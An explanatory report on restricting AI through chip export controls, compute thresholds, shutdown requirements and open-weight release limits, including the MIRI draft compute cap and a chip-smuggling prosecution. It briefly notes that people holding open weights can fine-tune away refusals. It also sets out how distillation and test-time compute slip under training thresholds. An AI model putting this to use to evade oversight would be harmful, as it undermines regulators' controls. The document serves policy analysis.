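# Restricting AI through chips, shutdown requirements and limits on open-weight models

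## Chips, model weights and the three kinds of restriction

Governments and researchers have proposed several ways to control powerful artificial intelligence (AI), three of which act directly on the technology. Governments can restrict or monitor the specialised chips that AI runs on. They can require developers to be able to shut down the models they operate. They can limit the publication of model weights, the learned numbers that let anyone with enough hardware run a model. How much each measure can achieve depends on how developers build a model, where it runs and who has a copy.

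### Training, weights and inference

A modern AI model is a neural network, made up of layers of simple processing units joined by connections. Its weights are the numbers that set the strength of those connections. During training, the developer feeds the network huge amounts of text, images or other data, and an algorithm adjusts the weights to reduce the network's errors. Everything the model has learned is stored in the weights, which a computer can copy like any other file.

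The first and largest phase of training takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of chips, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an assessment by more than 100 independent experts. Developing a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars. Developers then fine-tune the model, or train it further on a smaller, more specific set of examples, to suit it to a task or make it refuse dangerous requests. Fine-tuning needs far less computing power than the first phase, and other people who have the weights can use it to remove the refusals.

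Inference means running a trained model to produce outputs, such as the answer to a question. One answer takes very little computing power compared with training, but a popular service produces answers for millions of people. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) concluded that inference already used most of the world's AI computing power, while a single copy of a large model might need only a few dozen chips. Newer "reasoning" models, which work through intermediate steps before they answer, use more computing power per answer. Even so, running one copy of a leading model does not take the vast industrial facility needed to train it, which limits what chip controls can restrict.

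Specialists call computing power "compute" and usually count it in floating-point operations (FLOP), each a single arithmetic step such as a multiplication. A group of chips that can perform 10²⁰ operations a second would take about eleven and a half days at full speed to complete 10²⁶. Sastry and colleagues reported that the compute used to train notable models doubled roughly every six months between 2010 and 2023, because developers found that more compute reliably produced more capable models. Lawmakers can therefore pick out the largest models with a compute threshold, an amount of training compute above which a rule applies.

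An AI chip is a processor built to do many of these calculations in parallel. The best-known examples are the graphics processing units (GPUs) that the American company Nvidia sells for data centres. Google designs its own AI chips, called tensor processing units.

### Hosted, open-weight and open-source models

Most people use hosted models. The provider keeps the weights on computers it controls. Users reach the model over the internet, through an application such as ChatGPT or a programming interface that lets other software send it requests. The provider can put filters, account checks and usage logs between the user and the weights. Some providers let customers fine-tune a hosted model without giving them the weights.

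An open-weight model, such as DeepSeek's R1 or Meta's Llama 4, is one whose weights anyone can download. Users can run it on private machines, study it, alter it and pass it on without the developer seeing any of this.

News reports often call these models "open source", but that term has a stricter meaning. The Open Source Initiative, which sets standards for open-source licences, defines an open-source AI system as one that anyone is free to use, study, modify and share for any purpose. The developer must also release the complete code and enough information about the training data for a skilled person to build a substantially equivalent system. Llama does not meet this definition because Meta attaches restrictive licence conditions and withholds the training code. The distinction matters less for control, because the weights are what a person needs to run the model or remove its safeguards.

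Open release has large benefits. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), by the safety organisation Concordia AI and the Chinese developer Z.AI, points out that outside researchers can check a developer's claims against the model itself. Organisations with sensitive data can keep that data on their own premises, and speakers of less common languages can adapt a model for themselves when its developer had no commercial reason to do so. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) describes open weights as one of the main routes to AI capacity for countries that cannot train their own models, and treats this benefit and the security risk as inseparable.

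Open-weight models are also closer to closed models in capability than they once were. Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026) reported that the UK's AI Security Institute put the best open-weight models four to seven months behind the best closed ones in cyber capabilities. The smaller gap makes open models more useful to everyone, including people who want to misuse them.

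### Why regulators look to chips

Chips are physical objects, while data, algorithms and weights are information that people can copy very easily. Sastry and colleagues, 19 researchers from OpenAI, research institutes and universities, based their case for regulating compute on four properties that follow largely from this difference. AI chips are detectable, excludable and quantifiable, and they come from a concentrated supply chain. The group rated compute "high" on all four properties and rated data, algorithms and human talent "high" on none. These ratings are the group's own judgements, but it gives concrete reasons for them.

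Large collections of AI chips are detectable because they need a lot of power and space. A supercomputer with 20,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips draws more than 25 megawatts, excluding cooling, and sits in an industrial building that needs permits. But finding the building does not reveal what the computers inside are doing. Most large data centres also do work unrelated to AI, and *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) found no published study of how often power readings would mistake another heavy workload, such as a climate simulation, for AI training. Developers may also learn to spread training over many smaller sites, which would make it harder to detect.

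Chips are excludable, meaning that whoever holds them can keep other people from using them, if necessary by disconnecting the network cable. A chip that is busy with one customer's calculations also cannot do another's. Once information is published, however, nobody can keep others from using it, and any number of people can use it at once. In the 1970s, for example, the US government tried and failed to restrict access to RSA, an encryption algorithm.

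Chips are quantifiable because an inspector can count them and look up how many operations per second each one performs, how much memory it has and how fast it exchanges data with neighbouring chips. No comparable measure exists for the skill of a research team. But regulators have so far lacked an independent measure of how developers use the chips. Ansari observes that oversight in the EU, the US and the UK has relied on compute figures that developers report themselves.

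The fourth property is concentration. Making an AI chip takes several steps, and a few firms dominate each one, so governments have only a small number of companies to deal with.

| Step | What happens | Main firms |
|---|---|---|
| Design | Engineers lay out the chip's circuits | Nvidia, AMD, Google (with Broadcom), Amazon (with Marvell and Alchip); Huawei in China |
| Lithography equipment | Toolmakers build the machines that print circuits with light | ASML in the Netherlands |
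| Fabrication | Factories print the circuits onto silicon wafers | TSMC in Taiwan; Samsung in South Korea; SMIC in China |
| High-bandwidth memory | Memory makers produce the stacks that feed data to the processor | SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea; Micron in the US |
| Advanced packaging | A plant joins processor and memory into one unit | TSMC |
| Data centres | Owners install the chips, use them and rent them out | Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Oracle |

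The chip supply chain is narrowest at the machinery. The most advanced chips depend on extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography, and only ASML has developed commercial EUV machines. *A forecast of Chinese DUV and EUV photolithography progress* (Low, Turner and Dean, 2026) reports that each machine has more than 100,000 components and that ASML relies on 5,100 suppliers. Memory makers need the machines as well as processor factories. SK Hynix plans to buy about $8 billion worth by the end of 2027, according to *SK Hynix invests in EUV as AI boom tightens conventional DRAM supply* (Garg, 2026). A government with authority over ASML's sales therefore has influence over several steps in the supply chain at once.

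Further down the chain, the research group Epoch AI estimates that TSMC controls about 90% of advanced fabrication. It also estimates that Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon together used over 90% of the world's high-bandwidth memory and advanced packaging in 2025, but only about 12% of its most advanced processor wafers. Many of the remaining wafers go into phones and personal computers, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026). A restriction on memory or packaging would therefore fall almost entirely on AI, while a restriction on advanced fabrication would also affect many other products. Epoch AI found that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024.

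This concentration may not last. China is building its own chain, in which Huawei designs chips and SMIC makes them, but it started well behind. *Can China's chip ambitions reshape the global tech landscape?* (Lee, 2026) cites an analysis in which the most advanced chip made in China in late 2025, a Huawei phone processor, performed about as well as a three-year-old flagship Android phone. China's prototype EUV machine had produced no chips when Tom's Hardware reviewed the evidence in August 2026. The official target for the first output was 2028, but people familiar with the project considered 2030 more realistic. Low and colleagues take the late 2030s as their starting point for Chinese EUV machines on a commercial scale. These dates are compatible, since ASML needed decades to develop a commercial machine. They imply that regulators who rely on the present bottleneck have perhaps a decade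 to use it, and less if China advances faster than ASML did.

### When each restriction acts

Chip controls can restrict AI development before a model exists. An export control requires a government licence to send a product or technology to foreign countries or persons, and it can keep chips from a would-be developer altogether. Other controls would apply after a chip is sold. Location verification is any method of checking that a chip is where its owner says it is. A chip off-switch is a mechanism in the chip that stops it working unless an authorised party keeps renewing permission. Because inference also needs chips, chip controls can affect models already in use.

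Shutdown duties apply while a developer is running a model. They require the developer to have a shutdown capability, meaning the technical ability to slow, suspend or stop the model.

Release limits apply before the developer publishes the weights. *Beyond the Binary* (2026), for example, proposes tiers of openness based on how well the developer has demonstrated that the model is safe. Many arguments about such limits depend on marginal risk, the risk a release adds beyond what existing models and other tools already make possible. But the *International AI Safety Report 2026* cautions that a series of releases can raise the total risk substantially even if each adds an acceptable amount.

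Suppose a company rents 20,000 chips to train a model, offers the model as a hosted service for a year and then publishes the weights. During training, every control is available. The government can refuse an export licence for the chips, and the cloud provider that owns them can check who its customer is or cut off the job. The company can stop the run at any time. Nobody outside the company can use the model yet, and the decision about release has not been made.

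Once the service opens, customers send requests but never receive the weights. The company can block dangerous requests, close accounts, fix a flaw for all users at once or withdraw the model, so a shutdown requirement has a clear target. If the company refuses to act, the cloud provider can turn off the machines, which Sastry and colleagues compare to web hosts taking down sites that sell illegal drugs. Limits on releasing the weights can still take full effect. The company's control is already imperfect, though. Thieves could copy the weights, although no such theft had been publicly confirmed by December 2025. Competitors can also reproduce part of the model's ability without the weights by training a smaller model on its answers, a method called distillation.

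Once a company has published a model's weights, it cannot recall the copies that other people have saved or make those people install a fix. It can close its own service and ask download sites such as Hugging Face and GitHub to remove the files, which will deter casual users. A shutdown order addressed to the company stops only the copies it runs, and a release limit can affect only models it releases later.

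Chip controls still have some effect after a model's weights are published. Tse and colleagues think the most serious misuse is mainly confined to well-resourced groups, because the largest open-weight models still take substantial compute and expertise to run and modify. But running one copy takes so few chips that regulators would find it extremely hard to locate. They have a better chance of limiting a large service built on the published weights than of stopping a small group from running the model in private.

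All three restrictions could reduce competition by favouring the largest firms. Licences, monitored hardware, shutdown systems and safety tests require money and specialist staff, which the largest firms already have. A start-up or university might have to give up building advanced models, and limits on open weights could also take away the models it would otherwise have built on. Critics of compute licensing have warned that it could shut out smaller developers and give large firms influence over their regulators.

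## Compute thresholds and caps, and how falling costs erode them

Lawmakers use compute thresholds because they cannot test a model for dangerous abilities before it exists. A threshold can apply before training, since developers have to plan and pay for large training runs in advance. But compute is only a proxy for dangerous abilities, so a threshold can cover harmless models and miss dangerous ones.

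### Estimating the compute behind a model

Developers usually estimate the training compute of a language model with a short formula:

C = 6ND

C is the compute in FLOP, N is the number of parameters, or weights, in the model, and D is the number of tokens (words and pieces of words) processed in training. For each token, the computer performs about two operations per weight, a multiplication and an addition, and about four more to work out how the weights should change, for a total of about six.

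Suppose a developer trains a model with 400 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens. The estimated training compute is 6 × (4 × 10¹¹) × (1.5 × 10¹³), or 3.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP. That is 3.6 times the European Union's threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP and 36% of the 10²⁶ FLOP threshold that California and New York use.

A regulator can check such a figure against the hardware. One Nvidia H100 performs roughly 10¹⁵ operations a second at the precision common in training. If the developer gets 40% of that in practice, 16,000 H100s need about 65 days for the run. If a developer used those chips for a year and reported the same total, the regulator would have reason to question the report.

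For "mixture of experts" models, which use only some of their weights for each token, the formula should count only the active parameters, because unused weights require no arithmetic. The model underlying DeepSeek's R1 has 671 billion parameters but uses about 37 billion for each token, and DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens. The active parameters give about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, which is below the EU threshold, whereas counting all 671 billion would give about 6 × 10²⁵, far above it.

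Rules can apply to hardware as well as models. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 required owners to report any cluster in a single data centre that could perform more than 10²⁰ operations a second and whose machines were connected above a set speed.

### What crossing a threshold triggers

The same order required developers to report training runs above 10²⁶ operations. The EU's AI Act uses a threshold ten times lower, presuming that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP has capabilities that could pose "systemic risk". A provider may contest that presumption, and the European Commission can also designate smaller models.

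The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (SB 53, 2025) returned to a threshold of 10²⁶. It counts compute from the original training run and any later fine-tuning or reinforcement learning, in which a model makes attempts at a task and learns from the scores. New York adopted the same definition in the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), which rewrote the state's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act. The governor signed the amendment in March 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*.

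The *AI Kill Switch Act*, a bill that Representative Ted Lieu introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives in July 2026, sets its threshold in dollars instead.

| Rule | Threshold | What crossing it triggers | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| US executive order of 2023 | More than 10²⁶ operations; 10²³ for models trained mainly on biological sequence data | Developer reports its training plans, its protection of the weights and its safety-test results to the government | President Trump rescinded it in January 2025 |
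| EU AI Act | More than 10²⁵ FLOP | Provider notifies the Commission, tests the model, assesses and reduces systemic risks, reports serious incidents and secures the model | Duties began in August 2025, enforcement in August 2026 |
| California's SB 53 | More than 10²⁶ operations | Developer publishes a report on each new model and reports critical safety incidents within 15 days; if its revenue exceeds $500 million, it must also publish and follow a safety framework | In force since January 2026 |
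| New York's RAISE Act, as amended | More than 10²⁶ operations | Largely the same duties, with 72 hours to report an incident | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Compute worth more than $100 million at US cloud prices | Company offering the system to others, with at least $500 million in revenue from it, must be able to shut it down | Bill |

None of these rules forbids a large training run. A developer that exceeds a threshold faces paperwork, testing or a duty to prepare for emergencies, but may continue.

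The dollar test allows more compute as chips get cheaper, without anyone amending the law. If an H100 rents for $2 an hour and delivers 40% of its peak, $100 million buys about 7 × 10²⁵ FLOP. If the rent halves, the same money buys twice as much. Earlier bills combined a dollar test with a compute test. An analysis by the California State Assembly describes SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, as covering models that took more than 10²⁶ operations and cost more than $100 million. A&O Shearman's *New York enacts Responsible AI Safety and Education Act* describes a similar double test in the original RAISE Act. Under either text, the law would have stopped covering a run of 10²⁶ operations once chips became cheap enough.

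Lawmakers know that a fixed threshold becomes outdated, and they disagree about who should change it. California's Department of Technology must review the state's definitions every year from 2027, but it can only recommend changes to the legislature. The AI Kill Switch Act would have the Secretary of Homeland Security update its definitions yearly by rule. Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* reported that a 2025 federal bill with a threshold of 10²⁶ would have let the Secretary of Energy propose a new definition, subject to a joint resolution of Congress. Officials can act faster than legislators, but developers have less certainty if officials can change the threshold alone.

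Officials who have the power to change a threshold quickly may still not do so. The Commission can change the EU threshold by itself. *EU countries will soon be informed on updating 'systemic' AI model threshold* (Bertuzzi, 2025) reported that France and Germany were pressing it in mid-2025 to raise the threshold to spare local firms, and that experts including the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio also favoured a revision. By April 2026 the Commission had still not committed to revising it. *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reported that tens of models were likely to exceed the threshold within months.

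### Two effects of cheaper training

Whether to raise or lower a compute threshold is less obvious than the European debate suggests. In *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023) traced the falling cost of training to better chips and algorithms. The number of operations a dollar buys on AI chips doubled about every two years. In image recognition, new algorithms halved the compute needed for a given accuracy every nine months between 2012 and 2022. Training an image classifier to 93% accuracy on a standard test cost more than $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021.

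Their model combines the two trends. An investment of *i* dollars buys a compute budget *b* = f_h(*i*), where f_h is the price performance of hardware. That budget produces a model with performance *p* = f_a(*b*), where f_a is the efficiency of the algorithms. So *p* = f_a(f_h(*i*)), and both functions improve with time. Better algorithms erode both a FLOP threshold, which limits *b*, and a dollar threshold, which limits *i*, but cheaper chips erode only the dollar threshold.

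With this improvement, a given level of performance costs less each year, so more people can reach it (the access effect). A given amount of money also buys more performance, so the biggest spenders can reach higher levels than before (the performance effect).

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) cites a historical estimate that the compute needed for a given capability falls threefold each year. This example applies that rate to a model that needs 10²⁶ FLOP and $100 million today, and assumes that the price performance of chips doubles every two years.

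| Years from now | Compute for the same performance | Cost of that compute | Compute today that would match a future 10²⁶ run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10²⁶ FLOP | $100 million | 10²⁶ FLOP |
| 1 | 3.3 × 10²⁵ | $24 million | 3 × 10²⁶ |
| 2 | 1.1 × 10²⁵ | $5.6 million | 9 × 10²⁶ |
| 3 | 3.7 × 10²⁴ | $1.3 million | 2.7 × 10²⁷ |

The middle columns show the access effect. Within the first year, a developer could match today's model without triggering the California or New York laws, and soon after the second year it could do so below the EU's threshold. The last column shows the performance effect for a company that never raises its compute, though leading companies do. If a company also quadruples its compute every year, in line with the historical doubling every six months, its effective compute grows twelvefold a year.

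A regulator who wants to watch the most advanced models should therefore raise the threshold, or it will soon cover dozens of ordinary ones, but keeping a particular ability out of most people's hands requires lowering it. SB 53 takes the first approach, with a yearly review meant to keep the definition "at the frontier". The California Legislature acknowledged the drawback in its findings, saying that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may pose catastrophic risks in future and require further legislation.

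Pilz and colleagues think monitoring the most advanced models is still worthwhile, because dangerous abilities will probably appear first in the models of the largest investors. Defenders can use the time before others catch up to prepare, for example by finding and fixing software flaws. This works best where having the better model helps defenders. Biotechnology may favour attackers so heavily that a head start helps little. Many uses also have a performance ceiling, beyond which extra compute no longer helps the leader and others can catch up.

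### The falling price of use

On several estimates, the cost of using a model has fallen faster than the cost of training one. *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026) summarises research by Epoch AI, which found that the lowest price of reaching a given score on five tests of mathematics, science and games fell about 13-fold a year. In January 2025 it cost about 30 cents a question to score 75% on a set of PhD-level science questions. Less than 18 months later it cost four hundredths of a cent.

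The decline is steepest, at 75-fold a year, when a level of performance is new, and slows to 4.7-fold a year two years later. Roodman and Bye suggest that companies briefly charge a premium before competitors arrive. *The Price of Progress* (2025) found a slower decline of five- to tenfold a year, and cites other estimates ranging from about threefold to 1,000-fold, depending on the test and level of performance.

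The 13-fold figure doesn't belong in the training table above, because prices include profit margins and a developer can make a model cheaper to run without making it cheaper to train. Under the formula 6ND, for example, training a model with a quarter of the parameters on four times the tokens takes the same compute, but the model then needs a quarter of the arithmetic to generate each token.

Cheaper use still matters for control, because a training threshold doesn't cover it. Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* reported that the best open models that can run on a consumer graphics card trailed the frontier by a year or less on several measures. A gaming computer is enough to run those models, even if training them took a large cluster.

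### Ways round a training threshold

A developer can also improve results after training by letting the model reason at greater length, or produce many answers and pick the best. Generating a token takes about two operations per parameter, so a 10,000-token answer from the 400-billion-parameter model above takes about 8 × 10¹⁵ FLOP. A user could use a thousand times that on a hard problem and still use less than a millionth of the training compute. None of the FLOP thresholds in the table counts the compute users put into answers.

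The world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in the year to November 2026, while compute capacity grew 2.6-fold, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, a running list of its findings. Inference depends heavily on memory and the links between chips, which a count of operations doesn't measure.

Distillation is harder to legislate for. Suppose the 400-billion-parameter model writes a trillion tokens of answers, which takes 8 × 10²³ FLOP, and a developer trains a 30-billion-parameter model on them, which takes another 1.8 × 10²³. The EU's rules count the compute used to generate training data, but the total is still only about a tenth of the EU threshold. The smaller model will not match the larger one in everything, but it can acquire much of the ability that the threshold was meant to catch.

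New York's original RAISE Act addressed this by covering models distilled from a frontier model if the compute for the distillation cost more than $5 million, as A&O Shearman explained. The amended definitions no longer contain that clause.

### Proposals for a hard cap

A hard cap goes further than any of these laws by forbidding training above a set amount of compute. An early draft, *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023), borrowed principles from the treaties on nuclear and chemical weapons. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) reviews other proposals, which would reserve large training runs for an international institution. Bilge would put a joint laboratory in charge of all models above 10²³ FLOP and ban everyone from exceeding 2.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Miotti and Wasil would hand development above 10²⁴ FLOP to a multinational consortium. Cass-Beggs and others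 would base the limits on judgements of risk rather than FLOP figures.

Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in the US published a full draft agreement in November 2025. They want to prevent artificial superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks, until someone can build it safely. They think this could take decades. The US and China would lead the agreement and draw in other countries, with sanctions and, as a last resort, stronger action to disrupt any project that defied it.

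The draft by Scher and colleagues would ban new training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ would need approval and monitoring, and smaller ones would need neither. The group estimates that DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP and OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-120B about 5 × 10²⁴, so the ban would rule out new runs of either size. People could keep using existing models. The group set the cap low because nobody knows how much compute a dangerous model would take.

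A second limit would require any cluster more powerful than 16 H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, to be housed in a monitored facility. At 40% of peak speed, 16 H100s take about 18 days to perform 10²² operations and about five years to perform 10²⁴. The limit would therefore make it impractical to train a forbidden model in an unmonitored facility, at least at first.

Both limits weaken as algorithms improve. If training efficiency triples each year, an ability that takes 10²⁴ FLOP now would take 10²² in a little over four years, and a developer could then train a model with that ability without asking permission. To keep unmonitored clusters from reaching the same ability, the hardware limit would have to fall from 16 H100s to about five after one year, two after two years and less than one after three. Inspectors would then have to monitor ordinary computers, which Scher and colleagues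 doubt is possible and say would be wrong even if it were.

The true rate may be higher. A post on the forum LessWrong, *Catch-up algorithmic progress might actually be 60 per year*, argued that the compute needed to match an existing model falls 60-fold each year. One person who replied thought 60-fold was too high but threefold was too low. At 60-fold, the drop from 10²⁴ to 10²² would take less than 14 months.

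### Objections to the MIRI draft

Scher and colleagues propose countering this erosion by restricting research on more efficient algorithms, which they admit is controversial and normally a bad idea. They argue that if only compute were capped, progress would continue through software. They worry more about sudden advances than about the steady trend. By one estimate, the transformer, the network design behind today's language models, cut the compute required 7.2-fold by itself, and a secret improvement of that size would defeat the cap without warning.

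They argue that governments could enforce the research ban through interviews, whistleblowers and intelligence work, because only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the necessary skills. This is the weakest part of the plan. An algorithm is information and lacks the physical properties that make chips easy to find and count. If AI systems come to do much of the research themselves, as the group fears, tracking skilled people will be a poor way to find where research is happening.

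Scher and colleagues argue against waiting until the danger is clearer, because developers cannot reliably predict when a dangerous ability will appear. A late halt would also be harder to enforce, they argue, because governments would have to control the use of existing dangerous models as well as the training of new ones, and more chips would have spread. They also argue against relying on defences and adaptation, because some technologies, perhaps including biological weapons, favour the attacker too strongly.

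Another objection is that the draft is too lenient because it leaves the chips in place, so a country that withdrew could quickly start a large training run. Destroying the chips and the factories that make them might give other governments a decade or more to react. The group chose to keep them so that people could still use existing AI, and relies on inspection and the threat of enforcement to deter countries from withdrawing and starting such a run.

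The monitoring could also serve an authoritarian government. Scher and colleagues accept this but consider an uncontrolled race more dangerous, because it could leave one company's leaders in control of a superintelligence.

The group treats a 10% chance of human extinction as reason enough for a halt. In a 2023 survey that it cites, 38% of researchers at leading AI conferences put the chance of an "extremely bad" outcome at 10% or more if AI outperforms humans at every task. Most respondents put it lower, and someone who thinks the risk is very small has little reason to accept a ban on research and decades of inspections.

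The group concedes that neither the US nor China was worried enough in 2025 to sign, and proposes starting with confidence-building and transparency measures. But a later agreement would need a lower cap. If training efficiency triples each year, an agreement that took effect in 2028 would need a cap of about 3.7 × 10²² FLOP to forbid what a cap of 10²⁴ would have forbidden in 2025.

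## Export controls: deciding who may buy AI chips

Since October 2022 the United States has restricted who may buy advanced AI chips, though no government has adopted a cap on training compute. The US controls apply to chips made almost anywhere, because nearly every leading factory depends on American tools, software or designs. There is now four years of evidence on how well the controls work, although much of it comes from criminal cases.

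### From classification to resale

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, runs the controls. Suppose an American manufacturer wants to sell AI servers to a data-centre company in Malaysia. The manufacturer first classifies the product. The Commerce Control List classifies chips above certain performance limits as 3A090 and servers containing such chips as 4A090. Exporters normally classify their own products, though they can ask BIS for a ruling.

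The manufacturer then checks the destination, the buyer and the intended use. A sale of listed chips to China needs a licence. Since 2023, a licence has also been required for sales anywhere in the world if the buyer or its ultimate parent company is headquartered in China or another country under a US arms embargo. Under the 2023 rules, a sale to the Malaysian subsidiary of a Chinese internet company therefore needs a licence, although a sale to a Malaysian-owned buyer does not.

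When a sale needs a licence, BIS consults the Departments of Defense, State and Energy. If they disagree, the case can go up through a series of committees and finally to the president. Officials start from a published policy for each type of sale. Under a "presumption of denial", they refuse unless the exporter gives them a strong reason to approve. Under "case-by-case review", they have no presumption either way.

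The restriction still applies to the chip after the first sale. If the Malaysian company resells its servers to a firm in Shanghai, US law treats this as a re-export, which needs an American licence even though neither company is American. The US can prosecute the people involved or put a company on its Entity List, which cuts it off from American technology. In practice, the original seller has to notice warning signs, such as a new company ordering more servers than its building could power.

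### Total processing performance

The main performance limit is a figure called total processing performance (TPP):

TPP = operations per second, in trillions × bit length of the operation

Bit length is the number of binary digits the chip uses for each number in a calculation. Chips work faster on shorter numbers, so multiplying by the bit length makes speeds at different bit lengths comparable. If a chip supports several bit lengths, the highest result counts. The calculation leaves out "sparsity", a shortcut for skipping zeros that doubles many of the speeds Nvidia advertises.

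An H100 performs about 989 trillion 16-bit operations a second, so its TPP is 989 × 16, or 15,824. The H20, which Nvidia designed for the Chinese market, performs about 148 trillion, for a TPP of 2,368.

| Nvidia chip | 16-bit operations per second (trillions) | TPP | Memory bandwidth (terabytes per second) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 312 | 4,992 | 2.0 |
| H100 | 989 | 15,824 | 3.35 |
| H20 | 148 | 2,368 | 4.0 |
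| H200 | 989 | 15,824 | 4.8 |
| B200 (Blackwell generation) | 2,250 | 36,000 | 8.0 |

Any data-centre chip with a TPP of 4,800 or more is in the most restricted class. Since 2023 the rules have also used performance density, which is TPP divided by the area of the chip in square millimetres. Without it, a buyer could get round the limit by joining many small, efficient chips together. A chip with a TPP of at least 1,600 is in the most restricted class if its density is 5.92 or more. A second class starts at a TPP of 2,400, or at 1,600 for chips with a density of at least 3.2. Nvidia had kept the H20 just below every limit, with an area of about 814 square millimetres and therefore a density of 2.9.

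TPP is a good guide to how useful a chip is for training. The H20 has 15% of the H100's TPP, so a developer would need about 107,000 H20s to match the 16,000 H100s in the earlier training example. TPP is a poorer guide to inference, because a chip that is answering one user spends much of its time fetching weights from memory. If a 30-billion-parameter model stores each weight in one byte, the chip has to read all 30 gigabytes to produce each token, so memory bandwidth limits its speed. An H20 can produce at most about 133 tokens a second, compared with about 112 for an H100, despite its lower TPP. The H100 is faster when it serves many users at once, because it can use each weight it fetches for all of them.

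### Changes in US policy since 2022

The October 2022 rule restricted a chip only if it had both a TPP of at least 4,800 and connections to other chips of at least 600 gigabytes a second. Nvidia responded with the A800 and H800, which had slower connections but kept the processing power of the A100 and H100. Chinese companies could buy them legally for about a year. In October 2023 BIS dropped the connection test and added performance density, which ended those sales. Nvidia then designed the H20.

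In January 2025, in its last week, the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which extended licensing to most of the world. The US and 18 close allies would have been able to buy freely, while China, Russia and other embargoed countries would have remained shut out. Every other country would have had a ceiling of 790 million TPP through 2027, or about 50,000 H100s, with exceptions for small orders and approved companies. The administration wanted to stop chips from reaching China through third countries and to keep the largest data centres in the US and allied states. The Trump administration withdrew the rule in May 2025, two days before companies had to comply, arguing that it would burden American firms and damage relations with the dozens of countries given second-tier status.

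Policy on the H20 changed even faster. In April 2025 the US government told Nvidia it needed a licence to sell the chip to China, which stopped the sales. In July the government said it would grant the licences, and in August Nvidia agreed to give it 15% of the revenue from these sales. By then Chinese officials were discouraging companies from buying the chip. In December President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell China the much more powerful H200 in return for 25% of the revenue.

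BIS turned that decision into a rule in January 2026. The rule introduced case-by-case review for chips with a total processing performance (TPP) below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6.5 terabytes a second. The H200 falls within these limits, but the B200 does not. An exporter has to show, among other things, that the sales will not cause shortages for American customers, and an independent laboratory in the US has to test the chips. For each product, the TPP shipped to China may not exceed half of what the exporter sells in the US. Washington was still allowing H200 sales case by case in early December, according to *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026).

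In May 2026 the Commerce Department issued guidance on foreign subsidiaries of Chinese firms, buyers that the 2023 headquarters test was meant to cover.

Supporters of the H200 policy see it as a compromise that earns revenue and keeps Chinese developers on American hardware that is one generation behind. Critics point out that the H200 has more than six times the TPP of the H20, which the same administration had, nine months earlier, considered too dangerous to sell without a licence. Companies and foreign governments have had to plan data centres, which take years to build, around rules that have sometimes lasted only months.

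### How many chips are smuggled

Researchers have to infer the scale of smuggling from the cases that come to light. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, used public evidence to estimate in 2025 that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips had reached China illegally in 2024, with a median estimate of 140,000. This estimate of the total could be wrong by a factor of ten. The Financial Times examined sales contracts and company filings, interviewed people in the trade, and reported that at least $1 billion worth of Nvidia's restricted chips reached China in the three months after the government stopped H20 sales.

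The U.S. Department of Justice's *Three Charged With Conspiring To Unlawfully Divert U.S. Artificial Intelligence Technology* describes a case that prosecutors brought in March 2026 against a co-founder of the server maker Super Micro Computer, a manager in its Taiwan office and an outside broker. Prosecutors allege that the three used a company in Southeast Asia as a front, and that it bought about $2.5 billion worth of servers in 2024 and 2025 while claiming to be the final user. A logistics firm then allegedly repacked servers in unmarked boxes and sent them to China. Prosecutors say that at least $510 million worth went there between late April and mid-May 2025.

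If an eight-chip server cost $400,000, that sum would have bought about 10,200 chips. If those chips performed like H100s, they could have trained the 400-billion-parameter model from the earlier example in a little over 100 days. One shipping route could therefore have supplied, in less than a month, enough hardware to train a model well above the EU's compute threshold.

The front company allegedly rented a warehouse and filled it with thousands of dummy servers, which did not work but looked like the real ones. Super Micro's auditors inspected the warehouse in August 2025. Before a separate inspection by the Commerce Department, surveillance cameras recorded the broker and another man using a hair dryer to move serial-number stickers onto the dummies.

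On 8 December 2026 prosecutors added a Chinese businessman to the case and for the first time connected it to Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud company and Nvidia customer. The Straits Times' *US alleges Chinese CEO worked with S’pore-based Megaspeed to divert Nvidia technology* (2026) reported that he allegedly paid for servers for Megaspeed and its customers and coordinated their shipment to China. The broker pleaded guilty in October, the co-founder has pleaded not guilty, and the other two men are fugitives. Prosecutors have charged neither company. Megaspeed says its business is lawful. Super Micro blames "three rogue individuals" and says it stopped dealing with Megaspeed in February 2025.

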